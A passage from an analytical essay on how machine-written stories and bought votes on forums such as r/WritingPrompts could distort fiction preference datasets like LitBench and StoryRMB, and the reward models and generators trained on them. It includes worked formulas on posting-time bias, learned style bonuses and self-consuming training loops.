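The foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. Its director-general, Farook (2026), reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that staff had interviewed all the regional winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The foundation was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the stories, and Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the regional winners since 2012, ended the arrangement.

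The best argument that the detector was right is that it flagged none of the winners from earlier years. With five regional winners a year, about 55 of the stories date from before ChatGPT. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such fiction would have had only about a 6% chance of flagging none of them. It would also have been very unlikely to flag three of five human-written stories in one year. Critics such as Kejera (2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*) argue that detectors are unreliable and biased against non-standard English. But the earlier winners came from the same regions, so a general bias against their English is a less likely explanation.

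That comparison is about the detector's average performance, so it can't prove how any one writer worked. Drafts and notes are more direct evidence, and the foundation, unlike Pangram, had access to them. Farook's statement lists the kinds of documents the staff examined but doesn't describe their contents, so outsiders can't weigh them against the detector's result.

If the writers are right, a detector's flag doesn't prove that a machine wrote a story, and removing flagged stories from a dataset would remove some of the best human ones. If the detector is right, readers' approval isn't a reliable sign of human writing, since at least seven readers per winning story, including experienced judges, preferred machine writing to thousands of human entries. That preference would also conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which trained writers disliked ordinary model prose, though models had improved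 since then.

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar dispute that autumn, when an article in The Atlantic alleged that the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, might be machine-written. The prize's trustees had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of work. They found no evidence that he had used generative AI and let the award stand, according to The Caine Prize's *Press*. From 2027, shortlisted writers will have to make a declaration about AI.

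### Whether readers learn to reject machine prose

Votes could become a better filter if readers learn to recognise machine writing and dislike it. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* attributes the Commonwealth judges' choices to their not having read much AI prose. The article finds similes that sound pleasing but make little sense in all three flagged stories, such as a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". In the winning story from the Pacific, which the detector did not flag, a woman skinning a lamb is reminded of her newborn son, and the comparison reveals something about her.

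The contrast is persuasive, but the critic already knew which stories the detector had flagged. Haverals and Martin's experiment showed that such knowledge can change how people judge the same words. Some of the suspicion also came from outside the story. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* mentions enthusiastic posts about AI on Nazir's LinkedIn account, which judges reading anonymous entries didn't have as a clue.

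Chakrabarty and colleagues' results offer firmer support. The trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt when the detector rated it more likely to be machine-written. Clichés explained part of this. General readers showed no such tendency. Some people therefore reject recognisable machine prose, and perhaps others would too after reading more of it.

That might not last. In the same experiment, fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and other habits that made the ordinary models' text recognizable, and the trained writers then preferred the machine's text. Readers who have learned to dislike one model's style may have to learn to recognize the next model's.

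Some real-world behaviour also fits the idea that readers resist machine writing. Submissions that La Cava and colleagues' detector flagged scored lower on r/writing, whose members presumably pay more attention to prose than most, and on r/CryptoCurrency, which had been fighting AI posts for some time. Machine-written novels on Amazon had weak launch sales, which also fits, although their share of sales was rising. Poor marketing or authors releasing too many books could also explain the weak sales.

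The Reddit results show little sign that readers had learned to reject machine text by the end of 2024. In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments were still outscoring human ones on r/relationship_advice, and in 2026 more people still preferred the AI passages in the New York Times quiz. This may be partly because readers have trouble recognizing machine text. When CJR asked readers to tell real opening lines of news stories from ChatGPT's versions, the average score over nearly 1,500 attempts was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 10% got all five right.

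Votes can count against a machine-written story even if most readers don't recognise it as one. Suppose 100 people vote on a story, with 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes, for a score of 60. If ten of them, including eight who would have upvoted it, recognise it as machine-written and downvote it, it gets 72 upvotes and 28 downvotes, and its score falls by about a quarter, to 44. A human writer's story could lose as much if the same ten people wrongly suspected it was machine-written.

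None of these studies followed the same readers over time. Comparing results from different years can't show whether taste has changed, because the models and the texts also changed. Researchers could show a fixed set of human and machine stories to new groups of readers every year. If readers' preference for the machine-written stories fell, that would be good evidence that they were tiring of that style. Readers may also come to prefer visible flaws. A FlowingData post raises the possibility that they will one day look for "craggly imperfections" as signs of a human author, which would put polished human prose at a disadvantage.

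### Automated and purchased votes

All of this assumes that a vote represents somebody's opinion. Votes cast by scripts, or by people paid to upvote whatever the buyer chooses, do not depend on the quality of the story or on whether a machine wrote it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many votes on story forums are fake, because Reddit publishes a story's score but not the accounts that voted. A score of 60 might come from 60 readers, or from 20 readers and 40 accounts controlled by one person. La Cava and colleagues did not check for such votes, but they found that about 2% of active users posted all the machine-written text. If some of those users controlled several accounts and upvoted their own comments, machine text would score higher even if no reader preferred it. The bot network that attacked r/AskHistorians in 2023 had enough accounts to do this, though it may not have done so.

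In the blind experiments, general readers slightly preferred ordinary machine writing, so their votes would raise the scores of many machine-written stories a little. Bought votes would raise the scores of a few stories by a lot, and those stories could be human-written. Removing every machine-written story from a dataset would also remove readers' votes on those stories, but it would keep any votes that human authors had bought for their own.

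Deleting the bought votes would not restore the original score either, because even one extra upvote can attract more, as the earlier experiment with random votes showed. Suppose a story would have reached a score of 60 on its own, but its author buys 20 upvotes in the first few minutes. The story moves to the top of the page, more people read it, and it ends the day at 150. Subtracting the 20 bought votes leaves 130, which is still 70 points too high. Those 70 points come from real readers who might never have seen the story otherwise.

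## How machine-written stories distort preference pairs

LitBench is a useful case because its training and test pairs come from different periods. Fein and colleagues took the 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023, most of them between 2014 and 2022. The 2,480 test pairs use stories posted after 2 January 2023, when people could already use ChatGPT to generate a story from a prompt.

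Both halves went through the same filters. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes and had to be between 50 words and 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) long. The two stories in a pair had to differ by at least 25% in upvotes, and the higher-scoring one had to have been posted later. The higher-scoring story was also the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until the longer story scored higher in only half of them.

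None of these filters concerns who wrote a story. Fein and colleagues describe the stories as human-written in both versions of the paper (July 2025 and March 2026), but report no check for machine-written text in either.

The researchers read 50 pairs by hand to see why stories won, and noticed twists, jokes and wordplay. They weren't looking for machine-written stories, though about five of the pairs would have contained one if 5% of the stories had been machine-written. For the 2026 version, they also trained a small model to sort the differences between chosen and rejected stories into 32 features, which a language model then described in words. For example, a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts counted in a story's favour, and sustained first-person narration counted against it. None of the ten features they list is machine-like prose. This is weak reassurance, because emotional reflection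 of this kind could be common in machine-written stories too, and the features predicted the winner only 61% of the time.

### Old stories or new ones

Fein and colleagues chose recent test stories partly to avoid ones already in language models' training data, which may include much of r/WritingPrompts. A model trained on a story together with its score, or with comments praising it, may reproduce the readers' verdict without judging the writing. Its test accuracy would then overstate how well it judges writing.

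Overlap with test sets is also a problem for people who train models on the forum's stories. RLAIF removed overlaps with LitBench from its training set, *WritingPrompts Filtered Dataset (LitBench Decontaminated)*, but did not consider other test sets.

Avoiding old stories means accepting newer ones, some of which may be machine-written. Another collector, jonathanli, made the opposite choice in *human-essays-reddit*, stopping at 16 August 2022 to try to keep every sample human-written. Stories from before that date are very unlikely to be machine-written, but almost every current language model may have been trained on them.

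The dilemma mainly affects testing. A reward model is supposed to learn from its training stories, so it does little harm if the underlying language model has already read them, and a developer can safely train on old stories. A test story has to be both new to the model and written by a person.

The benefit of using new stories also lasts only a few years. Fein and colleagues claimed it only for language models whose training data ended early enough to exclude those stories. A model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on stories from 2023 and 2024, so LitBench's test set may now include both stories the model has already seen and stories written by AI.

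### How many test pairs could be affected

Nobody has measured the share of machine-written stories in LitBench's test set. Suppose it is 5%, and that one machine-written story in a pair makes a second neither more nor less likely. Then:

pairs with at least one machine-written story = 2,480 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 242

About 236 of these would be mixed pairs, and in the other six a machine would have written both stories.

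Fein and colleagues' best reward model picked the chosen story in 78% of test pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. Untrained judges are general language models that are given both stories and asked to pick the better one. The difference of five percentage points is about 124 pairs, roughly half the number that would contain a machine-written story.

The label on an affected pair may still be correct. Contamination could explain the reward model's whole lead only if the two models performed equally well on the unaffected pairs and very differently on the affected ones. The last column of the table shows how large that difference would have to be.

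| Machine-written share of test stories | Pairs with at least one | Difference in accuracy needed on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | impossible |
| 2% | 98 | impossible |
| 5% | 242 | 51 percentage points |
| 10% | 471 | 26 percentage points |

If 5% of pairs are affected, contamination could explain the reward model's whole lead only if accuracy on those pairs were something like 90% for the reward model and 39% for the judge. A gap that large is unlikely, so the reward model probably does predict votes better than the judge. But contamination could still change the size of its lead by a percentage point or two.

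The true number of affected pairs could also be quite different from 242, because some stories appear in more than one pair. The test set has 4,960 places but only 3,543 different stories, so one popular machine-written story could affect several pairs.

Smaller differences are less reliable, and researchers still use LitBench to measure them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presented a way of training reward models to write a critique before choosing between two texts. It drew a tenth of its 60,000 training pairs from LitBench's training set and used all 2,480 LitBench test pairs as one of seven benchmarks. With the larger of its two base models, the method scored 69.58% on LitBench, against 69.33% for the best alternative, a lead of about six pairs. With the smaller model, the lead was about 35 pairs.

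If only 1% of the test stories were machine-written, the number of pairs containing one would be larger than either lead. The six-pair lead would mean little even if no test stories were machine-written, because chance can easily move a score on 2,480 pairs by a percentage point. Li and colleagues describe how they handled answer order and repeated pairs in LitBench, but they mention no check for machine-written stories.

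### The effect of posting speed

The pairing rule can bias the labels on mixed pairs. This follows from the rule, but nobody has measured how large the effect is on a real forum.

The later story in a pair must have the higher score, so it is always the chosen one. A machine-written story that appears first in a mixed pair can therefore only be the rejected story.

Suppose someone posts a chatbot's story six minutes after a prompt goes up, and a human writer replies an hour later. If the human story reaches a score of 300 and the machine-written one reaches 80, the pair enters the dataset with the machine-written story labelled "rejected". If the scores are reversed, the rule drops the pair. The dataset therefore includes the early story only in pairs it loses.

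The size of the bias depends on how often machine-written stories come first. Let e be the probability that the machine-written story is the earlier of the two, and q the probability that it gets the higher score. To keep the formula simple, assume that q is the same whichever story came first. The rule keeps a share (1 − e)q of all possible mixed pairs with the machine-written story as "chosen", and a share e(1 − q) with it as "rejected". If w is the share of the kept mixed pairs that the machine-written story wins, then:

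w / (1 − w) = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − e) / e]

The first factor on the right reflects readers' preference, and the second depends only on timing. The table shows the result if readers prefer the machine-written story 60% of the time.

| Machine-written story comes first (e) | Machine-written story wins among kept pairs (w) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 95% | 7% |

The labels match the readers' preference only when each kind of story comes first equally often. If machine-written stories come first 80% of the time, the dataset suggests a strong preference for human writing that readers in this example don't have.

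Real early replies also collect extra votes, but this changes the result little. Suppose the machine-written story gets the higher score 71% of the time when it comes first and 48% of the time when it comes second. With e at 80%, it wins 29% of the kept pairs instead of 27%. The head start makes the rule drop more pairs of both kinds, so its effects largely cancel out.

The direction of the bias on real forums is unclear. A chatbot can write a story in seconds, and someone who wants karma has a good reason to post early in a new thread. But that person might also wait to see which prompts become popular and post later than most human writers, in which case the rule would exaggerate readers' liking for machine-written stories.

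The same bias applies to any trait associated with writing quickly. Long stories take longer to write, so they will tend to be posted later, which may partly explain why the chosen story was longer in 65% of LitBench's pairs before the length correction. Readers may also like longer stories. Fein and colleagues could correct for length by counting words, but to correct for machine writing, they would have to know which stories were machine-written.

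### The learned bonus for machine style

A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to raise or lower a story's score for machine style itself. The size of this adjustment follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which relates stories' scores to their chances of winning a comparison. This result is derived mathematically, and researchers have not observed it in a model trained on forum votes.

Suppose a reward model gives each story a number for its other qualities and adds a bonus b if the prose reads as machine-written. When both stories in a pair are human-written, neither gets the bonus. When both are machine-written, both get it and the difference between them stays the same. So only mixed pairs affect b. If the two stories in a mixed pair are equal in every other way, the model predicts that the machine-written one wins with probability sigmoid(b). Training brings this prediction into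 line with w, the share of mixed pairs that machine-written stories actually win, which gives:

b = log(w / (1 − w))

If w is 60%, the bonus is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The bonus is the same whether mixed pairs make up 1% of the dataset or 20%, because their share does not appear in the formula.

The number of mixed pairs does affect how precisely b can be estimated. With n mixed pairs, the standard error of b, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is about 1 / √(n × w × (1 − w)). LitBench's own training stories are nearly all too old to contain machine writing, but a dataset of the same size could be built from newer stories. If 2% of the stories in its pairs were machine-written, it would have 43,827 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 1,718, mixed pairs. The standard error would be about 0.05, so the bonus of 0.41 would be far too large to be due to chance.

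| Machine-written share of stories | Mixed pairs among 43,827 | Bonus if w = 60% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.5% | 436 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 1,718 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 4,164 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

So if moderators remove half of a forum's machine-written stories and the rest win as often as before, the bonus stays at 0.41 and only becomes less certain. It falls towards zero if the remaining stories win closer to half the time, or if so few are left that training can't pick up the pattern.

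Posting speed directly affects the bonus. In the earlier example, readers preferred the machine-written story 60% of the time, but it was posted first 80% of the time and so won only 27% of the kept pairs. This makes the bonus log(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, so the reward model would penalise a style that the forum's readers mildly preferred.

The formula assumes that other traits balance. If machine-written stories are also longer or more polished, the model may attribute some of their wins to length or polish. If the stories differ in quality from pair to pair but the differences cancel out on average, the bonus is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The standard errors also treat every pair as independent, although LitBench uses many stories more than once.

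A real reward model has no separate setting for machine style either. It has to learn to recognise the style from the text, which should be feasible, since classifiers trained to do this perform very well. Fein and colleagues' length results show that a reward model can learn an incidental trait from an imbalance of about this size. When they trained a small model on pairs without the length correction, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. But all of those pairs differed in length. With 2% contamination, only about 4% of pairs would be mixed, and a real model might learn the bonus less completely from so few.

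### Pairs that assume the human story is better

When a pair contains one human-written and one machine-written story, some researchers label the human-written story as better instead of relying on votes. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of the training data of StoryReward, a reward model for fiction, and for part of StoryRMB, a benchmark for such models.

StoryRMB has 1,133 items, each with a prompt and four stories. A reward model has to pick the best story, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In 509 items, one story is a human-written reply from r/WritingPrompts and is always the correct answer. In the other 624, language models wrote all four stories.

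Existing reward models did much worse on the items with a human-written story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that these models tend to favour machine-written ones. They also tried an automatic scoring method, which found the correct answer in 94% of the all-machine items but only 54% of the items with a human-written story. One existing reward model was right 14.9% of the time overall. Random guessing would score about 25%, so this model must have systematically preferred some trait that is more common in the stories labelled as worse.

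The conclusion is plausible, but the labeling method probably exaggerates it. The researchers presumed that the human-written story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to verify this. They dropped 91 of the 600 items because the annotators were unsure. Annotators may be more likely to call a story the best when asked to confirm it than when ranking all four without a suggested answer. They were also students of English, who may be more critical than the average forum voter.

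The labels for the all-machine items have the opposite problem. Language models scored most of those stories first, and people then checked the ranking. Another language model is likely to agree with such labels, so the 94% partly measures how similarly language models score stories.

The stories labeled human-written in StoryRMB were almost certainly written by people, since they come from a dataset published in 2018. They may have been in the reward models' training data, but this evidently didn't lead the models to prefer them.

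StoryReward's training data is less certain. About 30,000 of its roughly 100,000 pairs match a human-written story with a language model's rewrite of it, which might change only the ending or the emotional tone. The human original is always the chosen story. When Xia and colleagues replaced these pairs with pairs of machine-written stories, StoryReward's accuracy on StoryRMB fell from 75.0% to 69.9%.

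The researchers used 20 samples to test the assumption that the original is better than the rewrite. Even if the original was better in all 20, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%, or some 4,000 of the 30,000 pairs. Some of the rewriting instructions make errors quite likely. One asks for more poetic and rhythmical prose and another for more inner conflict, either of which could improve a weak story.

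The assumption fails differently if the supposedly human original is machine-written. The pair then compares one model's story with another model's rewrite. The original may still be better, since a new ending can easily spoil a plot, but StoryReward learns to give a machine-written story a high score as an example of human writing. If 5% of the originals were machine-written, this would affect about 1,500 pairs. Some of the originals came from Douban, a Chinese website, and Xia and colleagues don't give the stories' dates, so nobody can use their age to rule out machine writing.

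Xia and colleagues trained an early version of StoryReward on pairs in which the chosen story was always human-written and the rejected one machine-written. It scored below 30% on StoryRMB, barely better than guessing. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences in language instead of quality. Because machine-written stories won none of these pairs, the bonus formula sets no limit on the penalty for machine style.

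A preference for human writing can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that had learned only that preference would correctly answer all 509 items with a human-written story and about a quarter of the rest, scoring about 59%. The early model must have learned something narrower, perhaps patterns in the writing of the particular language models that produced its rejected stories.

Xia and colleagues changed their method so that one language model wrote with access to the human version and another wrote without it, and they labelled the first model's story "chosen". But the finished StoryReward may still rely partly on style. The stories it picks vary more in sentence length than the correct answers do, by about 12% on a standard statistical measure. The researchers suggest it may use this variation, which is typical of human writing, as a proxy for quality.

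### LitBench's reward model on machine-written text

Fein and colleagues trained their reward model almost entirely on human-written stories, so its 78% accuracy may not carry over to machine-written ones. They tested this on five writing benchmarks that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu released in 2025. The benchmarks consist largely of machine-written text, and random guessing would score 50% on them.

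| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy of LitBench's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

The model clearly beat guessing only on Style-Mimic, and beat it slightly on LM Arena. Machine writing isn't necessarily the cause of these weak results. The task and the judges' tastes also differed, since the benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts instead of whole stories and experts made many of the judgments.

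The researchers also tested the reward model on whole machine-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts from LitBench, then used the reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six people in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The 2025 version of the paper reports that they chose the story selected as best 57% of the time and the one selected as worst 41% of the time. The 2026 version gives 56.4% and 43.6%.

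This is a modest result, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart. But it isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because a story's score on Reddit combines many votes, while each judgment here came from one person. Ordinary readers disagree a lot about fiction, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average reader's taste would often be wrong about individual readers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories.

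These results can be used to estimate how contamination might change LitBench's ranking of the reward model and the judge. Suppose again that 5% of test stories are machine-written, which gives about 236 mixed pairs. Suppose also that the reward model is right on half of these pairs, in line with its near-chance results on machine-written text, and that the judge always picks the machine-written story, an extreme case of the bias that Xia and colleagues found. The judge's accuracy on the mixed pairs then equals the share of them in which the machine-written story won the vote.

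| Mixed pairs won by machine-written stories | Reward model on all other pairs | Judge on all other pairs | Reward model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 3.1 points |
| 60% | 80.9% | 74.4% | 6.6 points |

The reward model's published lead is five points. If machine-written stories mostly lose, perhaps because they tend to come first, contamination makes that lead look larger than it is on human-written stories. If they mostly win, contamination makes the lead look smaller. In both cases the reward model stays ahead, and both models judge human-written stories better than their published scores indicate.

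### Removed stories and the date of the download

The number of machine-written stories in a dataset also depends on the collection date, because an early copy of the forum includes stories that moderators later remove. Waiting gives moderators time to act and lets the votes settle, but the dataset then lacks human-written stories that their authors have deleted.

LitBench's test set can vary depending on when it is downloaded. Reddit users keep the copyright in their stories, so Fein and colleagues released the Reddit comment IDs and code for downloading the text, rather than the stories themselves. The code can retrieve only stories that are still on Reddit, so two research groups that follow the same instructions a year apart could test their models on different pairs.

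The list of pairs has changed as well. Originally, only 2,032 of the 2,480 pairs had identification numbers for both stories, according to danielfein's *LitBench-Test-Release*, the documentation for a cleaned-up version. The team recovered 425 missing numbers by matching the text of stories, bringing the total to 2,381 complete pairs. SAA-Lab's *LitBench-Test*, the test set's host page, also lists 2,381 pairs, although its description still gives 2,480. The missing 99 pairs are 4% of the test, close to the gap between the best reward model and the best judge.

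Deleted stories could reduce the set much further. *reddit deletions 3*, an analysis on the researcher Joseph Reagle's website, looked at 599 older Reddit posts with a good number of comments and found that 39% had since disappeared. It also found signs that Reddit removes the remaining posts of deleted accounts after 90 days. The rate for replies on r/WritingPrompts could be quite different. A pair is usable only if both stories survive, so if 10% of stories disappeared independently, 81% of the pairs would be left, or about 2,009 of the 2,480.

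A late download removes some contamination. Suppose 5% of the test stories are machine-written and moderators eventually remove half of those, but no human-written stories. The number of pairs with a machine-written story falls from 242 to about 119, and 2,358 pairs remain in total. The human-written story in each lost pair also drops out unless it appears in a remaining pair. If authors also delete their own stories, the losses may not be random. For example, a writer might take down a good story to sell it to a magazine.

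Researchers can look for deleted stories in an archive, but it will only have those that were still up when it collected them. *reddit uncensored*, a browser extension that restores deleted Reddit posts from one such archive, marks some as not found because they disappeared before the archive could copy them. An archive is therefore likely to miss the machine-written stories that moderators caught fastest and to keep those that stayed up for a few hours.

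LitBench's training pairs come from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, which contains 265,174 prompts with the text, score and posting time of their replies. Its description includes no collection date or method. This matters little for stories from before 2023, because almost none of the ones moderators removed would have been machine-written. If a dataset of stories from 2025 lacked the same information, researchers couldn't tell whether moderators had reviewed the stories before they were collected.

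## How votes on model text feed back into models

A developer can train the next story generator with a reward model that has learned to give higher scores to machine style. People can then post that generator's stories to the same forum, where readers vote on them again, and a small bias could grow with every round. Researchers and companies have carried out most steps of this loop separately, though often with something other than fiction.

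| Step | Status for fiction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People post machine-written stories | documented, amount uncertain | moderators' accounts, detector results for r/nosleep |
| Readers vote on them | documented, effect on scores unknown | the same detector flagged many of r/nosleep's top posts |
| Researchers turn the votes into pairs | documented, share of machine-written stories unknown | LitBench's test set and CreativePreferences both include stories posted after ChatGPT's release |
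| The pairs train a reward model | documented, mostly with human-written stories | LitBench's reward model |
| The reward model trains a generator | plausible | Alibaba has done this with votes on answers to questions |
| People post the new generator's stories | unknown | no posted story has been linked to such a generator |

The evidence for fiction is weakest in the last two steps. Fein and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 64 finished stories, which left the generator unchanged. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model designed for reinforcement learning on stories, so the technique exists for fiction. The generator in *Right in the Right Way* learned directly from high-scoring r/WritingPrompts stories, which the paper describes as human-written. If a similar collection of recent stories included machine-written ones that readers had upvoted, a generator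 trained on it would learn directly from them.

Forum votes create a feedback loop only if people post stories from a model trained on those votes. Most people who post machine-written stories probably use a popular chatbot rather than a research model, so the loop depends largely on whether chatbot companies train on forum votes.

### Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI

Reddit sells AI companies access to its content. In February 2024 it announced a licence with Google for $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). An agreement with OpenAI followed in May, for an undisclosed price. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement lets OpenAI display Reddit's content and train AI systems on its data, and that Reddit planned to offer its users tools built on OpenAI's models.

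Reddit's arrangement with Google has since become less certain. In September 2025 Reddit was in early talks about a new agreement that would tie it more closely to Google's AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). By July 2026 it was debating whether to renew because AI answers in Google's search results were taking away its visitors, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's licence to train on Reddit's content was still in place that month.

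Neither licence is evidence that a company uses the scores. A company can train a model to predict each next word of a story without using the votes. Machine-written stories would still enter the training data, but readers would have had no part in selecting them.

### Companies that have trained on forum votes

At least one large developer says it trains on forum votes. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, built preference pairs from the scores of replies on Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange.

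To choose among the three sites, the researchers trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each and tested all three models on five benchmarks. The Stack Exchange model did best on every one. On the benchmark made up of people's votes on chatbots' answers, it scored 62.8, while the Reddit model scored 55.1, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The researchers therefore left Reddit out and trained their main reward models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They then used the result in Qwen's internal training process and reported gains of 4% to 8% on their own evaluations.

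This work documents how forum votes reach a commercial developer's generator, but the votes were on answers to questions. It also gives some reason to doubt that the company would want votes on fiction. With more training pairs, the reward models got better at spotting errors but did not steadily improve on benchmarks of subjective preference, which are the closest to judging a story.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers gave preference models initial training on pairs built from Reddit upvotes, along with pairs from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, before fine-tuning them. This was before ChatGPT, so the votes were almost all on human writing. The paper doesn't show whether Anthropic still uses Reddit votes.

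### What repeated selection does to a model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs that people have picked. In each round, the model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, a measure of how much people like it. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

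If people choose among very many candidates each time, one round changes the share of each kind of text as follows:

new share = old share × exp(reward) / average of exp(reward)

The average is over everything the model currently writes, and dividing by it keeps the shares adding up to 100%.

Suppose a generator writes plain stories 90% of the time, comic stories 9% of the time and stories with a twist ending 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. These preferences are modest, since readers would choose a comic story over a plain one 62% of the time and a twist story over a plain one 73% of the time.

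| Rounds of selection | Plain | Comic | Twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

Comic stories at first make up a growing share of the model's output because readers prefer them to most of what it writes. Once twist stories are common, the share of comic stories falls too, even though readers like them as much as before. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process continues until only the texts with the highest reward remain.

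Twist stories spread more slowly when there are fewer candidates. If people choose between two stories at a time, a kind of story can at most double its share in a round, and twist stories reach only 5.8% after five rounds and about 25% after ten.

This selection is closely related to training with a reward model, in which developers usually train a generator to raise its reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with many candidates, one round of selection has the same effect as one such training run with a particular penalty strength, and ten rounds have the same effect as one run with a tenth of that penalty strength. Training on high-scoring stories, as *Right in the Right Way* does, can therefore push a generator in the same direction as a reward model would.

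The paper's experiments used simple artificial data and small images, with simulated choices instead of human ones. In one experiment, the selection rule favoured aeroplanes, and within ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing else. In another, the rule favoured any image that a classifier could identify with confidence. This rule did not select for a particular subject, but some subjects were easier to identify and gradually displaced the others. Something similar could happen with fiction if readers vote for polished prose and a model happens to write its most polished prose in one genre.

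### What fresh human stories change

The table above assumes that the generator learns only from selected machine-written stories. Ferbach and colleagues also studied training on a mixture. If h is the share of human writing in each round's training data, then:

new share = h × share in human writing + (1 − h) × share after selection

Suppose human writers keep producing plain, comic and twist stories in the original proportions of 90%, 9% and 1%. The next table shows the formula's results for the same rewards, again with many candidates per choice.

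| Human writing in each round | Rounds | Plain | Comic | Twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |
| half | 5 | 79.2% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| half | 10 | 74.2% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| half | long run | 70.1% | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| one tenth | long run | 14.2% | 2.3% | 83.5% |

Including human stories in the data prevents any kind of story from disappearing, but it doesn't restore the mix found in human writing. Even when half of the data is human, twist stories end up almost 19 times as common as they are in human writing. When only a tenth is human, selection largely determines the mix.

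The paper's guarantee limits how far the model can drift from human writing, but it holds only if the selected machine text makes up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter. The model may stay close to human writing above that level too, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Over ten rounds in which half the writing is human, the mix goes from about one twist story for every 90 plain ones to one for every 6. A researcher who tracked only the most common kind of story would see its share fall from 90% to 74% and might miss how much the rest had changed.

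### Manipulated votes and changing tastes

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone chooses according to the same honest preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, also consider people who choose dishonestly, such as users whom a rival company pays to spoil a model's training data. The model still improves by ordinary users' standards if the dishonest choices tend to agree with ordinary users' preferences, but the improvement may stall or reverse if they run against those preferences. The researchers found that adding human data isn't enough to prevent such a stall or reversal.

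Their formula can be applied to the three kinds of story. Suppose dishonest voters have the opposite preferences, with a reward of 1 for plain stories, 0.5 for comic and 0 for twist, and the generator learns only from selected stories. If these voters make 20% of the choices, twist stories still eventually replace the other two kinds. If they make 40%, twist stories level off at about 72% and plain stories make up the rest. Comic stories disappear in both cases because they are nobody's favourite.

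By this reasoning, buying votes for a story that readers like anyway does little damage to the generator. Buying votes for a story they dislike does more, but bought votes would have to decide a large share of the comparisons to change the outcome. That seems unlikely across a whole forum but possible in a small dataset.

Readers' tastes may also change as they read more machine-written text. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' taste moves part of the way towards the model's average output after every round. Without human data, the model can end up producing a single kind of text, and the starting point determines which kind. Plain stories could win simply because they were common enough at first for readers to get used to them. With enough human data in every round, the model and its users settle into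 the same state wherever they start.

The assumption that exposure makes people like a style more is important here, but it may be wrong for fiction. Readers may instead tire of a style and vote against it, which would slow or reverse the loop. Wei, Xie and colleagues tested their results on image generators and a small language model trained on news, with simulated users, so their experiments can't show how real readers respond.

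A forum also receives stories from several companies' models, and each company may train on text from the others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that learn from each other's output. More selection by users always brought a single model closer to those users' preferences, but with two models, more selection for one could leave either of them further from what its own users wanted. For example, if readers of r/HFY reward hopeful endings, their votes could make a model worse for people who want horror.

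### Model collapse

The loop through votes is different from model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text from earlier models, with or without votes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less well, increasingly produced the most predictable text, and began making errors that the first model would never have made. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

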